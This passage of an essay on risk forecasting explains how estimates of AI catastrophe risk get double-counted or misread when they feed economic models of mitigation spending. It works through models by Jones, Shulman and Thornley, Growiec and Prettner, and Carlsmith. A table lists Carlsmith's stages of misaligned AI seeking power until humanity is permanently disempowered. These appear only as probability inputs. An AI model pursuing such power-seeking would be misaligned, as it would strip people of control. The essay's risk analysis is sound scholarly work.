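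Nielsen calls "probability of doom", or P(doom), a badly misleading concept because people's choices can make catastrophe almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He grew frustrated when people at AI companies used the term as though their own decisions had no effect on the probability. Yudkowsky also objects to P(doom) and would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

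Nielsen's complaint applies mainly to a forecast given on its own. A person who gives 40% under business as usual and 10% after a strong international agreement has shown how much they expect the agreement to help. Greenblatt's range of 7% to 75% does this in more detail. Yudkowsky's question has the advantage of making people name an action, but policies usually reduce a risk without eliminating it. Two people might name the same treaty while one expects a 1% risk afterward and the other 30%. Several measures that are too weak alone might also be enough together. Asking for the probability of catastrophe under each of a few named policies keeps the focus on specific actions and allows for partial success.

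Some decisions still require a single number. A foundation dividing its budget between AI and pandemics has to decide how much weight to give each expert, and relying on a favorite gives the others none. It can defensibly average estimates that share a baseline and have roughly the same date, if it also looks at their spread. A government choosing between policies would learn more by evaluating each one under the main competing views, and it may find some worthwhile under all of them.

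## Counting the response twice in risk models

People often put a catastrophe estimate into a model. An economist might use one to work out how much a government should spend on AI safety, and an analyst might lower one to allow for laws that seem likely to pass. If the estimate already accounts for society's response, lowering it again for that response makes the risk look smaller than it is.

### How large the error is

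A forecast u equals the business-as-usual estimate b multiplied by the response factor m. A modeler who mistakes the forecast for a business-as-usual estimate will multiply by m again and get b·m² instead of b·m. Ord's figures for total risk are 1 in 3 under business as usual and 1 in 6 as a forecast, so m is 1/2 and the mistake would give 1 in 12.

Counting the response twice multiplies the correct estimate by m, the fraction of the risk that remains after the response. The relative error is therefore largest when the expert expects a strong response. If the response removes a tenth of the risk, m is 0.9 and the estimate is 10% too low. If it removes four fifths, m is 0.2 and the estimate is a fifth of the correct value.

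Some risk estimates already include part of society's response. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 40% under business as usual, thinks voluntary precautions by companies will remove a fifth of it, and reports 32%. She has already multiplied by a factor, m1, of 0.8. A modeler thinks the whole response, including those precautions and new laws, will halve the risk, so m is 0.5. His forecast should be half of 40%, or 20%. To get there from 32%, he should multiply by m/m1, which is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Multiplying by 0.5 would count the companies' precautions twice and give 16%.

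If the expert expects more from society than the modeler does, he should raise her estimate. If her number contains a factor of 0.4 and he believes the true factor is 0.5, he should multiply her number by 1.25. Any discount would move it in the wrong direction.

Survey averages usually need a partial correction too. The ten experts in the earlier example gave a mean of 22.5%, which is three quarters of their business-as-usual risk, so m1 is 0.75. A modeler who halves the mean gets 11.25%, although all ten experts forecast 15%. The correct multiplier is two thirds, but a modeler can't work that out without knowing how many experts gave each kind of answer.

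Discounting an expert's estimate is correct when the response in the model goes beyond what the expert assumed. Shah excluded any further work by longtermists from his 10% estimate, so he could halve it to include that work without counting anything twice. But if an expert's forecast already includes some chance that a law will pass, subtracting the law's full effect once it passes counts part of that effect twice.

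The opposite error is to read a business-as-usual estimate as a forecast, as when someone quotes Ord's 1 in 3 as the chance that a catastrophe will happen. This leaves out the response and makes the risk too high by a factor of 1/m. Both errors can occur in the same comparison. If one analyst discounts Ord's forecast to 1 in 12 and another quotes his 1 in 3 as a forecast, they appear to disagree by a factor of four, although both started from Ord's estimates.

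### Starting from no mitigation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much income people should give up to make extinction from AI less likely. In his model, they divide their income between consumption and mitigation for a period of T years and then face the risk once. If each of N people spends x on mitigation, the risk is

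δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the probability of extinction with no mitigation, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective spending is. With no spending, the exponential term equals 1 and the risk is δ0. With unlimited spending, the exponential term falls to zero and the risk is (1 − φ)δ0.

In the baseline case, Jones sets the risk δ0 at 1%, assumes that spending can remove at most half of it, and gives society ten years to act. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He values a life at $10 million, which is roughly the figure American agencies use and about 180 times a person's yearly consumption. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on mitigation in each of the ten years, even if future generations are given no weight.

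The formula subtracts the effect of mitigation spending, which is a response to the danger, so δ0 must be the risk before that spending. Jones introduces the risk by citing AI Impacts' survey medians of 5% or 10%. In slides from August 2025, Jones uses the 5% median to argue that the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from Covid. But the researchers who answered the survey may have allowed for mitigation. If so, they were estimating the risk that remains after society's efforts, and a modeler who used their answers as δ0 would subtract the effect of those efforts twice.

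The choice of δ0 makes a large difference to the result. These figures keep the other baseline values the same:

| Risk with no mitigation (δ0) | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

Suppose the true δ0 is 1%, but the modeler uses an estimate of 0.5% that already assumes society's response will halve the risk. Recommended spending then falls by roughly half, from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. The proportional effect is smaller at higher risks, since going from 2% to 1% cuts spending by only about a third. At low risks, halving δ0 can eliminate the spending. Solving the same equation gives about 6% of GDP for a δ0 of 0.4%, but zero for 0.2%.

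The mistake can also lead to too much spending. Suppose a forecaster accepts all the baseline values and expects society to spend the ideal 15.8% of GDP. She forecasts a risk of 0.67%. A modeler who enters that as δ0 will recommend spending 11.4% of GDP and predict that a risk of 0.48% will remain. If society spends 11.4% in total, the risk will be 0.73% instead. If it spends 11.4% on top of the 15.8% it had already planned, it will spend about 27% of GDP, well above the ideal amount.

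Jones avoids this mistake by deliberately choosing a "relatively conservative" range of 0% to 2% for δ0 instead of using the survey medians. His baseline of 1% is a fifth of the lower median. If the surveyed researchers did allow for mitigation, the risk without it would be higher than they reported, which would strengthen his case for spending more. When he extends the range to 10%, the average recommended spending across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions rises from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of simulations in which the best amount is zero falls from 33% to 13%. Anyone who reuses his formula with a survey figure for δ0 risks counting the response twice.

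Even a true business-as-usual estimate would be too low for δ0, because current practice already includes some mitigation. Shah's estimate of 33–70% is closer to what the formula requires, because it assumes a world in which nobody at all tries to prevent extinction. It is many times his forecast of 5%.

The comparison with Covid has a related problem. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If the 0.3% reflects actual deaths, it is the risk that remained after people stayed at home and, later, got vaccinated, which was smaller than the risk they were responding to. Comparing AI's risk before mitigation with Covid's risk after it therefore makes the case for similar spending look stronger than it is. Jones says he doesn't want to dwell on the analogy, and the model's results don't depend on it.

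In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the survey figures on other grounds, including framing and overconfidence. He also doubts that mitigation can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. That makes double counting harder to spot. An expert who expects regulation to slow AI down may lower her estimate because powerful systems will arrive later, without thinking of the delay as mitigation. If a modeler asked whether she had allowed for safety spending, she would say no, and the modeler would then lower her estimate a second time for the same regulation.

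### Subtracting percentage points

A modeler can avoid some of this problem by directly estimating how many percentage points a policy would remove from the risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* does this for a package of American policies that includes AI safety research, new vaccines and measures against nuclear war.

One calculation uses published estimates for the next century, mainly Ord's. It combines his 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which gives at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics already allow for the response he expects from society, so lowering the 1.85% because governments are bound to act would count that response twice.

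Shulman and Thornley don't apply such a discount. They judge that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which they value at $646 billion or more for Americans alone. The 0.1 points are their own estimate, not a share of Ord's figure, so doubling his figure to remove the expected response wouldn't change the benefit, and the package would still be worth buying.

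Their estimate does need its own baseline. They imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This measures the benefit of deciding to fund the package only if the comparison is with what the government would otherwise do. Many of the pandemic measures come from the Biden administration's own budget request, so the government might have paid for some of them anyway. In worlds where it would have, the decision prevents nothing extra but also adds no cost, so the package could still be good value.

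Spreading a century's risk evenly over ten decades doesn't account for changes in society's preparedness, which Shulman and Thornley mention will probably improve. If it does, a forecast for this decade includes less of society's response than a forecast for the 2090s, so a modeler shouldn't use the same response factor for both.

They also give an example, with invented numbers, of how measures can make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, the other removes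 only 0.25. Adding the two separate reductions would therefore wrongly suggest that the measures together remove the whole risk.

A modeler can't detect double counting from the arithmetic alone. Suppose an expert allows for the monitoring network and forecasts a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, which the modeler then multiplies by 0.5 to get 0.25%. This is correct if the modeler is adding the effect of safer research, but wrong if he is allowing for the network, because the forecast already includes it.

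Historical frequencies can be a safer starting point for common dangers, though there is no such record for AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley observe that a pandemic as bad as Covid happens about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. That rate already reflects the precautions people took in the past, so lowering it to account for a new monitoring network doesn't count anything twice. Shulman and Thornley think new measures could easily reduce the rate by a fifth.

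### Dividing the risk into stages

Other models break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Society's response can affect every step, so a forecaster can easily include it without noticing.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities. AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives within some period (p1), it takes over the most important decisions (p2), and its goals conflict with human welfare (p3). If its goals are good at first, they may still go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct (p4). The total is

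p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

Growiec and Prettner choose values that roughly reproduce public estimates from PauseAI's list. For example, setting all four values to 50% gives about 19%, close to Bengio's 20%. They stress that the values are illustrations, not the views of the people named.

If a publicly stated estimate of AI risk already includes society's response, so do the model values fitted to it. The estimate used for Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses fears of extinction, is below 0.01%. It is matched with a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", in which the chance of a takeover is only 1%. On this reading, the estimate is low mainly because of human restraint, and a modeler who lowered it further because people will be careful would count that restraint twice. Nobody can tell whether Yoshua Bengio's estimate already includes society's response.

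A modeler also can't apply a discount for the total risk to a single stage, because the effect on the total depends on the stage. In the example where every value is 50%, halving p1 halves the total, but halving p3 lowers it only from 18.75% to 15.6%. The reduction is smaller because safety research that gives more AI systems good goals at the start doesn't help if those goals later go wrong and nobody can correct them.

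Growiec and Prettner don't apply a response discount. They calculate what a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would pay to eliminate the risk. If the starting risk is a forecast, this payment is in addition to the efforts the forecaster already expects, so the case for spending more than today would still hold.

Their use of LeCun's figure is closer to the opposite error. They set p3 and p4 at 1% each, describe this as in line with his estimate, and find that the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. But this calculation begins at the moment AI takes over, when the remaining risk is about 2%, around 200 times the figure they use for LeCun. His figure is so low because their scenario for him makes a takeover very unlikely. They say they assume nobody can halt AI development, but someone with LeCun's view would reject that assumption,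 and the result doesn't show how much consumption such a person should give up today.

Growiec and Prettner say they know of no expert estimates for their four stages, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave probabilities for six similar stages in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Each probability assumes that the earlier stages occur. The last column of the table gives an example of a response that could lower each one.

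| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Response that could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and outperforms humans in important areas | 65% | A halt to research |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Regulation |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Safety research |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | Testing and monitoring |
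| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | Shutting down dangerous systems |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Little |

The product is about 5%. (Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%, the figure that Shulman and Thornley cite.)

The fifth premise already includes society's failure to correct the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives its wording as power-seeking that scales to the point of "permanently disempowering all of humanity". The premise is false if people shut the systems down after an early disaster, or lose control and later regain it. The 40% estimate for this premise therefore leaves a 60% chance that AI systems seek power in harmful ways but people keep or recover control.

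A modeler who halves the 5% because early disasters would prompt governments to act is counting this correction twice. This has the same effect as lowering the fifth probability from 40% to 20%, so humanity would avoid permanent defeat in 80% of such cases instead of 60%. The modeler may have good reasons to believe that, but should then present the lower estimate as a disagreement with Carlsmith about the fifth premise, not as an allowance for something Carlsmith left out.

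The stages also show roughly how much the correction matters. If every high-impact failure grew into permanent disempowerment, the fifth probability would be 100% and the total would be 12.8%. Some failures might stay small without new effort, so removing only the response to failures would give a figure between 5% and 12.8%. The full business-as-usual risk could be higher still, because the estimates for the other premises may also allow for regulation or research.

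*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the last four premises without making each depend on the ones before it. That suits a discussion of whether each premise is true, but the dependence matters when replacing one of the probabilities. Carlsmith's 40% applies to a world where AI systems have already sought power and done serious harm, and people in that world would be far more alarmed than they are now. A general estimate of how likely governments are to control AI would probably be too pessimistic for that world.

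### A test for any input

A modeler can check an estimate in four steps before using it:

1. **Define the starting risk.** Decide whether the model needs the risk with no effort at all, with the effort people were making on a stated date, or with the effort they are expected to make.
2. **List the responses the estimate already includes.** For each possible response, ask whether the expert would have given a higher number if something had prevented it. If so, the estimate includes it.
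3. **List the responses the model adds.** Cross out any that are on both lists. If the estimate contains part of the response, multiply by m/m1 instead of m. Don't count a fall in the estimate that comes only from learning more about AI.
4. **If the second step has no clear answer, run the model twice.** Treat the estimate as business as usual in one run and as a forecast in the other.

Suppose an official will support a licensing law only if the forecast risk is above 5%, and thinks the expected response from society would halve the risk. If an expert estimates 12% without saying whether that includes the response, the forecast is either 12% or 6%, and the official should support the law in both cases. If the estimate is 8%, the forecast is either 8% or 4%, and the official needs to ask the expert whether the response was included.
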